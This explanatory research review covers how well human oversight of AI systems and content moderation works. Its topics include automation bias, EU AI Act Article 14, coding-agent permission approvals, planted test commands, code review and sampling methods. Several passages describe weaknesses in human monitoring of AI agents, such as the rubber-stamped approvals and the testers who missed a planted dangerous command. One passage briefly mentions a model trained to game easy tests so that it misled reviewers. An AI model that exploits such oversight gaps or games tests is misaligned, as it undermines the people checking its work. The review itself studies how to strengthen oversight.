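Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one here, so review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely. A less discerning reviewer can still be worth having if a missed mistake would do far more harm than a needless objection, as when an agent is about to delete a database.

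Reviewers can accept a machine's wrong suggestions (automation bias) or reject its good ones (algorithm aversion).

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended responses, and it was usually right. When it failed to report an event, students who had the computer noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the instruments contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time, although they had learned that the instruments were reliable.

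The first result is more convincing because the unaided group showed that people could do the task. However, the participants were students rather than pilots, and no lives were at stake.

Later experiments suggest that practice and explanations may not be enough to solve the problem. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants couldn't identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes another in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

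### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a much larger experiment with professionals, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, then played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers trained AI systems to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the money. A "generic" version used each applicant's gender, nationality and other characteristics, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

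The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also warned the group using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

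The professionals followed the generic AI about as much as the fair one, so the warning didn't make them noticeably more sceptical. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

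Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, the same rate as if they had followed the AI on one choice in ten and tossed a coin for the rest. Yet this small influence reversed the direction of the gender bias. People can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias if they don't reject the biased recommendations in particular.

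The experiment is a better test of whether people reject discriminatory recommendations than of whether they spot mistakes. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI than by making their own choices, so rejecting a discriminatory recommendation could cost them money. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

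### Hotline staff who saw through wrong scores

Reviewers sometimes correct a machine. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each case a risk score based on government records. A technical fault had made it display some wrong scores, and the researchers could later work out the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Human review undid part of the fault's effect, though the study doesn't show whether the children were better off.

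The information reviewers had probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Hotline staff had the caller's account as well as the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with something they had just heard. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only characteristics that the researchers had also given the AI. They might suspect the generic AI of bias, but they had no independent information to show that a particular recommendation was wrong. They also got no feedback on how their choices turned out.

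However, the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. The hotline's errors came from an unintended fault, while the generic AI's bias could be profitable. To isolate the effect of information, researchers would have to give some reviewers, chosen at random, an extra source of evidence, then count how many wrong recommendations each group overturned and how many it accepted. The study of Reddit moderators reversing bots measured reversals only among disputed cases, so it can't show how many bot errors went unnoticed.

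### How often people say yes to an agent

Most of the published figures on how often people approve agents' actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. The users, their settings and the agent's requests may all have changed between the two figures, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

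Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In Anthropic's data from 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

Experienced users let the agent do more by itself. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so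 the figures don't show how much any one person changes.

Interrupting more often doesn't necessarily make users better at preventing harm, because a user who is good at keeping an agent on task may still miss a command that exposes a password. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from developers. About 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

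AI agents also take more actions between instructions when the user has more expertise in the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt led to about five actions in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Agents' dangerous actions often involve decisions about how to do a task, where people are least involved.

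### Are users inattentive, or are the requests safe?

An approval rate of 97% could come from careful or careless users. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests and 100 of them are dangerous. Refusing all 100 instead of none would lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, and users also refuse some harmless requests because they want the work done differently.

| | Careful users | Inattentive users |
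|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 90 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2,910 of 99,900 | 2,986 of 99,900 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Anthropic thinks many users approve requests reflexively, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. But people have more reasons to reject a plan, since they may want a different feature or a simpler approach, so the gap doesn't measure carelessness.

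A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the evidence that people miss more when targets are rare.

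It was possible to recognise the commands, since Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them, though it may have had more context than the testers did. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer with work to lose might check more carefully. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used it to justify replacing most manual approvals with its automated check. It didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment measures their recall but not their precision.

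Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve some type of action without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

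Most requests are probably safe, and many users probably don't read them closely. The available data can't show how many dangerous requests real users approve. To find out, a company could plant test requests in the sessions of users who had agreed to it, and have experts judge a random sample of the requests people approved. Response times would also help, but only if the company compared them across different commands, because half a second is long enough to review a command that lists the files in a folder but not to read a ten-line script.

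There has also been little research on what people understand when they click "approve". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers interpret each permission request from a coding agent as it arrives.

### Who reads the code?

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared product as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague can review before they are added to the product. AI tools have increased the number of pull requests faster than companies have added reviewers.

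*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, which had also become larger. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

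The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality. But if 2% of changes need reversing, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 will go from 20 reversals to 40. Both figures also leave out faults that nobody has noticed, such as an undiscovered security hole.

Much of the code that AI agents submit to public projects has no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Its counts imply that a person took part in a recorded review of only 16%. The real share could be higher, since some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests get less review than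 human ones and reach the product faster, although their review coverage has been improving.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when human reviewers discussed AI-written code, they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments than they did on human-written code. This is consistent with the faster merging, because changes that nobody discusses can go through quickly while contested ones take longer. Review didn't necessarily take 11.8% more time, since a round can be a one-line question or an hour of testing.

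In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that they couldn't review code line by line as fast as agents produce it, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. These studies don't measure how many defects reviewers miss. The closest evidence is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which reviewers misjudged more programs after the model was trained to pass easy tests. To measure missed defects at work, researchers would need to plant known faults in human and AI code changes of similar size and purpose, then compare how many faults reviewers found in each.

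### What the EU's AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and for judging whether people can repay a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the requirement, says that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The company that supplies a system must build in suitable oversight measures, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

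- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

An extra rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the rule disproportionate. If each person wrongly confirmed a fifth of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. But two people looking at the same misleading photograph are likely to make the same mistake, so the share would probably be higher.

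The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and none on human oversight.

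### Can Article 14 be relied on?

Some of the requirements have a sound basis. People can't correct a system if they have no power to stop it, and the hotline study suggests that people correct a system better when they have information of their own. Requiring overseers to understand a system's limits should also help, at least if they can recognise when those limits affect a particular case.

Awareness of automation bias has much less support as a safeguard. The Joint Research Centre's warning about the generic AI had no noticeable effect on the professionals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, so knowing about incidents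 probably didn't make developers careless, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Letting people override an AI has a similar weakness. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation and often did, but the discrimination remained. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

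Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch and doesn't require anyone to test them on cases with known errors. A company could therefore provide training, clear explanations and a stop button without knowing what share of mistakes its overseers catch. Before the law's adoption, Walter argued that organisations should use human overseers only in settings where there is proof that they prevent harm.

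Automation bias can be hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a machine unduly influenced someone requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In hiring, the company that built the system and the employer that uses it may disagree about what is fair, so there may be no agreed right answer. The article concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now. The lack of an agreed answer is an obstacle for a court examining one rejected job application, but less of one for an employer, who can test overseers on applications where the correct decision isn't in dispute.

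On present evidence, a regulator shouldn't assume that a system is safe just because a trained reviewer can overrule it. Relying on that reviewer would be much easier to justify if the company had measured how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches and how many of its correct decisions the reviewer overturns.

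## Which designs make human review more accurate?

Reviewers' mistakes have different causes, and a design that prevents one kind may do nothing for another.

### Letting a language model sort the queue

In many queues, most items break no rule. These items take up reviewers' time, and people miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare. A language model can help with both problems by removing clearly acceptable items before human review.

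*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea at Google on 50,000 English comments. Google's reviewers had judged 40,000 of them to be hate speech, harassment, violent extremism or election misinformation, and the other 10,000 to be acceptable. The researchers treated these judgments as correct, although a recheck of 500 comments suggested that about 8% of the "acceptable" ones broke a policy. They then tried Google's PaLM 2 model in several roles.

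| Role | What the model does | Result on the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Removes acceptable items before people see them | Removed 85% to 99% of acceptable comments while keeping 95% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on clear violations without waiting for a person | Caught 49% to almost 100% of violations at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Makes every decision | Matched reviewers on 90% to 98% of comments |
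| Checking people's decisions | Sends disagreements to another reviewer | Disagreed with 7.4% of decisions |
| Assistance | Highlights relevant words for the reviewer | Tested only on a live queue |

Half the comments in each simulated queue were violations, which makes rapid escalation look safer than it would be in practice. For hate speech, the model caught 61% of violations at 95% precision. If only a tenth of the queue were violations, precision would fall to about 69% at the same settings.

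The model was more useful for checking people's decisions than its accuracy suggests. The researchers reviewed 400 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy. Rechecking only the disagreements, one decision in 14, could therefore uncover many mistakes, though the researchers weren't trained reviewers and sometimes lacked the context to decide.

Google then ran two pilots on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were unfounded. In the first, the model classified 2,700 random items over 30 days without affecting any decisions. It could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. If 270 of the items were violations, the filter would have removed about 13 of them along with 1,100 acceptable items.

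That is only 46% of the acceptable items, far below the 85% or more in the simulations. One likely reason is that the live model had to apply simplified versions of more than 20 policies at once. The filter would have raised the share of violations in the remaining queue from 10% to 16%, which might also help reviewers notice them. But Google would need to keep checking a random sample of what the filter removed to discover the 13 lost violations.

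In the second pilot, the model highlighted words that might indicate a violation. Reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no reliable change in speed. The reviewers had volunteered for the feature, and Thomas and colleagues compared the results with those from the previous two weeks rather than with those of a randomly chosen group. Each period covered a little over 500 items. If a tenth of those were violations, the 9-point rise in recall would mean catching about five more violations, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

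A model can also rank items for review instead of removing them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a queue that showed moderators the tweets that seemed most hateful and were getting the most engagement first. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, but at least ten times as many were needed for Arabic. Ranking makes better use of reviewers' time, but it doesn't help them judge each post more accurately.

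The best evidence on routing AI outputs between human and AI reviewers comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). In it, people and an AI with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. When confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead.

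| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The team chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. Routing also can't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. The figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and that people did not decide 125 of those.

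### Planting items with known answers

Planted items can show which reviewers miss violations, and they may keep reviewers alert by making violations seem more common. Airports have used them for years in threat image projection, where software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the system reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

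Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. To find out whether screeners' scores on these images reflected real skill, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

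Airport screeners' scores on planted images are useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats people would catch. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than on planted images. Earlier research at another airport found that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners were improving or had started to recognise the images.

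Scoring individual reviewers also requires many planted items. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 items on average. If 2.9% of items are planted, a moderator who reviews 700 items a shift would see 100 planted ones in five shifts. A programmer who approves 50 agent commands a day would need more than three months.

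Anthropic avoided this problem in its experiment with dangerous commands by measuring testers as a group, so readers can infer very little about any one tester from the result.

Planted items can be hard to disguise. TSPA notes that they may not work when reviewers normally look at a user's history, or when an old case involved a danger that has since passed. They also need an undisputed answer, so the picture of the baby that Christopher Gray argued about with his auditor would have been a poor test.

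Laboratory results are mixed on whether planted items improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for rare letters among similar ones. They found 76% of the real targets when researchers planted extra targets and 68% when they didn't, with no reliable increase in false alarms. In another experiment in the paper, people searched for two letters, but the researchers planted only one, and detection improved only for that letter. If the same is true of AI review, planting familiar attacks won't help reviewers notice a new kind of failure.

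Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted items with double reading, in which two people check every image and a third settles disagreements. To keep the workload equal, they had one person check each real image and added planted images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic tumour images, people who were shown planted images found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They seemed to have lowered their threshold for reporting a tumour without getting better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, none of them radiologists.

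### Asking several people

A second or third opinion helps most with random slips. Suppose three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time, a gain of nine points. Suppose instead that all three misread the same rule and are all wrong on the same 12% of items. To be right 85% of the time overall, each must be right on 96.6% of the remaining items. If their errors on those items are independent, the majority vote is right on 87.7% of all items, so about 70% of the gain is lost.

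Jain and colleagues' results show a similar shortfall. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Five independent raters with that accuracy would reach about 90% by majority vote, but the actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, reached 80.6%. Some sentences were probably hard for everyone, and counting ties as "inaccurate" may also have affected the result.

Companies can also use a rule other than majority vote. The next table assumes a queue of 10,000 items, 1,000 of them violations, and independent reviewers who each catch 85% of violations and wrongly flag 15% of acceptable items.

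| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 850 | 1,350 | 39% |
| Any one of three flags | 997 | 3,473 | 22% |
| At least two of three flag | 939 | 547 | 63% |
| All three must flag | 614 | 30 | 95% |

The "any one flags" rule suits cases where a miss would be disastrous and a false alarm only causes a short delay. The "all must flag" rule suits penalties that are hard to undo, such as closing someone's account. When reviewers share blind spots, "any one flags" catches fewer violations than the table suggests, and "all must flag" produces more false alarms.

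Experiments on double reading, in which two people check the same item, have had mixed results. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which the second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first, but other researchers have found a benefit. A vote among reviewers also doesn't settle disagreements about values, which jury learning tries to address.

### Escalating hard cases

Escalation gives difficult items to someone who knows more. In a simple version, two people judge every item, and an expert decides only the items they disagree on. Two independent reviewers who are each right 85% of the time will disagree on 25.5% of items. If the expert is right about 95% of those, overall accuracy is 96.5%, and each item needs about 2.3 reviews, compared with three if every item got a third review.

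This design also fails when reviewers make the same mistakes. If both reviewers make the same mistake on 12% of items, they disagree on only about 6%, and the expert sees only those. Overall accuracy is then 87.6%, even though the expert is as accurate as before. The company might take the low disagreement rate as a sign that its reviewers are doing well.

Letting reviewers decide when to escalate has a similar weakness, because someone who is confidently wrong won't ask for help. Speed targets also discourage escalation if it takes extra steps. A better system would also send the expert a random sample of items on which all reviewers agreed, and items on which a model disagrees with them. The Google comments suggest that a model can find reviewers' mistakes, but they don't show how much escalation to experts improves accuracy on a working platform.

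### Clearer rules and calibration sessions

Yang and colleagues propose a question-by-question measure of agreement that can show which rule needs rewriting. Reviewers can also hold calibration sessions, in which they label the same items, discuss their disagreements and settle how the rule applies.

TSPA points out that audits and appeals can detect errors but can't prevent them. For example, if one office never received a training update, marking down its moderators doesn't fix the cause. TSPA's guide recommends finding out when and where a problem began, then checking whether the solution worked.

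Software could also show reviewers the relevant rule. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using a model to highlight the policy clause that applies to a post, so moderators don't have to search through a long document. This should help moderators who have forgotten a rule, but it could do harm if the model picks the wrong clause and the moderator never checks the others.

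There is little direct evidence that calibration makes reviewers more accurate. When Meta retrained its reviewers, their labels changed, but its figures don't show how many of the new labels were right. In the TASTE study, discussion didn't raise overall agreement among AI safety researchers, although the discussion was meant to exchange views rather than settle on a common rule.

Agreement among reviewers is also the wrong measure of whether a calibration session worked, because the session can teach everyone the same mistake. A fair test would randomly assign reviewers to calibration or extra practice, then score both groups on new items that independent experts had labelled. The practice group is needed because reviewers may improve without any discussion. Jain and colleagues' raters were right 75.1% of the time in one round and 82.7% in a later one, though the later group may also have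 included more of the better raters.

### Showing reviewers an AI's critique

Some reviewers miss a fault because they don't know enough to recognise it. In 2024 OpenAI tried to help them with CriticGPT, a model that wrote comments about possible bugs in ChatGPT's code. To train and test it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, then used the descriptions as reference answers (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

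CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. The procedure also favoured bugs that were hard for the AI to catch, because contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who edited its comments produced critiques with fewer nonexistent problems than the model alone and caught a similar number of real ones. Reviewers often deleted its suggestions and less often added their own. The experiment measured the quality of the critiques, so it doesn't show whether reviewers made better decisions about which code to accept.

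DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to an AI that gives them a persuasive explanation. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing people different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it was least sure about. Accuracy reliably improved only when people saw search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

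When people saw this evidence but not the AI's verdict, they were right 79.3% of the time if the verdict was correct, up from 71.3% without help. If the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0% versus 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made people reliably less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent this.

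Having one AI argue that a sentence was accurate and another argue that it was inaccurate avoided the harm but gave no reliable benefit. People may have ignored both arguments.

Combining the evidence display with routing and a majority vote raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But in the later round, when raters were more accurate on their own, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new reviewers could therefore keep using it long after it has started to lower their accuracy. To detect this, the company would have to keep giving some randomly chosen reviewers no assistance.

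### Sampling for rare failures

Even an excellent reviewer can't measure a rare failure from a small sample. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube needs roughly 100 violating videos in a sample to estimate prevalence to within about 20%. The usual 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is approximately

1.96 / √(number of failures found)

With 100 failures, that is 19.6%. If an AI system fails once in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would have to read about a million random outputs to find 100 failures. At five minutes each, that would take 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

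Weighted sampling reduces the amount of review needed by checking suspicious items more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of outputs high-risk, those outputs contain 80% of the failures, and reviewers read 50,000 high-risk outputs and 240,000 low-risk ones.

| | High-risk outputs | Low-risk outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs | 1% | 99% |
| Number reviewed | 50,000 | 240,000 |
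| Failures found | 400 | 5 |
| Failure rate in the sample | 0.8% | about 0.002% |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 80 per million | about 20 per million |

The total is about 100 failures per million, or one in 10,000, again to within about 20%. This takes 290,000 reviews instead of a million. Without the correction, 405 failures in 290,000 outputs would give a rate 14 times too high.

Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that choosing items by risk score as well as views produced 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size. The number of labels needed probably falls by a smaller factor. In the example above, the weighted sample contains failures at 14 times the ordinary rate but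 cuts the number of reviews by only about 70%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the few failures with low risk scores.

A poor classifier makes weighted sampling less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as every output has some known chance of selection. Reviewing only the high-risk outputs would miss the other 20 failures per million. Liu recommends always choosing part of the sample without regard to the classifier's score, especially because people who upload bad videos may learn to evade the classifier. When failures are very rare among low-risk items, the sample may contain no failures from that group, and standard formulas can then make the estimate look more certain than it is. Unfinished reviews can also cause bias if violations take longer to confirm than acceptable items.

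Weighted sampling also relies on reviewers' labels being right. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that Arnold Barnett, a professor whom Google had retained, called YouTube's approach "thoroughly sensible". That supports the statistics, but good statistics can't rescue bad labels. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for labelling errors:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

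In the earlier example, reviewers with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flagged 5.085% of a million outputs, and the formula gives the correct failure rate of 0.1%. But if the developer had estimated the false alarm rate at 4.9%, the formula would give 0.22%, more than twice the true rate. An estimate of 5.1% would give a negative rate. When failures are much rarer than false alarms, developers should have experts recheck the flagged items rather than rely on the formula.

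### How strong is the evidence?

The grades below are judgments about accuracy, not cost or reviewers' health. For weighted sampling, accuracy means how close the estimated failure rate is to the true rate.

| Design | Live moderation | Laboratory tasks and simulations | AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and routing by a model | Moderate: Thomas and colleagues tested a filter on a live queue, but without acting on its decisions | Moderate: good results on labelled comments, in queues with unusually many violations | Moderate: a small gain in Jain and colleagues |
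| Planted items to measure reviewers | Weak: in use, with the best evidence coming from airports | Not applicable | Moderate for groups: Anthropic's test of command approvals |
| Planted items to improve detection | None found | Mixed: fewer misses, sometimes with more false alarms | None found |
| Several reviewers per item | Weak: common, but little published measurement | Mixed: people often miss the same targets | Moderate: a gain of 5.5 points, far less than independence would predict |
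| Escalation to experts | Weak: common, but little published measurement | Weak: the arithmetic is favourable only if mistakes are independent | None found |
| Clearer rules and calibration | Weak: training changes labels, but its effect on accuracy is unclear | None found | Weak: discussion didn't raise overall agreement in TASTE |
| Highlights, evidence and critiques from an AI | Weak to moderate: large gains in a small pilot with volunteers | None found | Mixed: evidence helped less practised raters, while verdicts misled people when the AI was wrong |
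| Weighted sampling | Strong for reducing the number of reviews: Pinterest uses it daily | Strong, provided the labels are right | None found, though the same mathematics applies |

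## Which designs reduce psychological harm to reviewers?

Some designs that make review more accurate also expose reviewers to more disturbing material. Assigning a violent video to three reviewers instead of one means two more people have to watch it, and planted violations add to what each reviewer sees. Employers have tried to limit the harm by altering the material, supporting reviewers and changing the job. Researchers have tested only some of these measures, mostly on people who did simulated moderation for an hour or less, and the results have often been disappointing.

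### Blurred and grey pictures

In 2019 Facebook began letting moderators blur pictures and videos or mute the sound. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested several ways of blurring images with online workers, who each sorted nine images into categories such as "graphic content" and "safe". Some workers saw the original images and others saw a fixed blur. Three more groups started with a strong blur. One group could reduce it with a slider, another could permanently clear small patches by clicking, and the third could clear it temporarily by hovering with the mouse.

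A medium fixed blur lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and a strong one lowered it by 27. With the three adjustable designs, accuracy stayed within five points of the unblurred version, and none took reliably longer. People using the slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw the originals, and people using the hover design expected the work to be less exhausting. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design.

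The evidence for these benefits comes from small groups. The published percentages imply that about 12 of 30 people who saw the original images thought the job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 7 of 38 who used the hover design. Participants also had to guess how they would feel after a day of such images, having seen only nine.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested simpler changes on working moderators at Google in 2019. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which moderators found frustrating. Negative feelings didn't change with either.

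However, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, cite more recent research by an overlapping team that found no benefit from either change. In the first of its two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 309 online workers to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. In the second, 365 people chose a format for the whole session. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% blur, and half of those who kept the originals said they did so to judge accurately.

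| Study | Control over the image | Positive mood | Negative mood | Number of intrusive memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Adjustable for each image | Better with the slider | No difference | Not measured |
| Google's moderators | Could restore the original | Better with greyscale, worse with blur | No change | Not measured |
| 2026, first experiment | None | No difference | No difference | No reliable difference |
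| 2026, second experiment | One choice for all images | No difference | No difference | No reliable difference |

None of the studies found that altering images reduced negative mood, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their findings on positive mood differ, and the way they measured it may be part of the reason. Google's moderators had already spent two weeks working with the original images, so they knew what had changed and may have expected to feel better, whereas people in the first 2026 experiment saw only one format.

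Control may also matter. Someone who can unblur a small part of an image may be able to decide without seeing the rest, which a single choice at the start of a session doesn't allow. But control can't be the whole explanation, because Google's moderators could reveal a blurred original by hovering over it and still felt worse. A control that takes a lot of effort may be worse than none. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, 51% of people who had to click to unblur each patch expected the job to drain them, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals.

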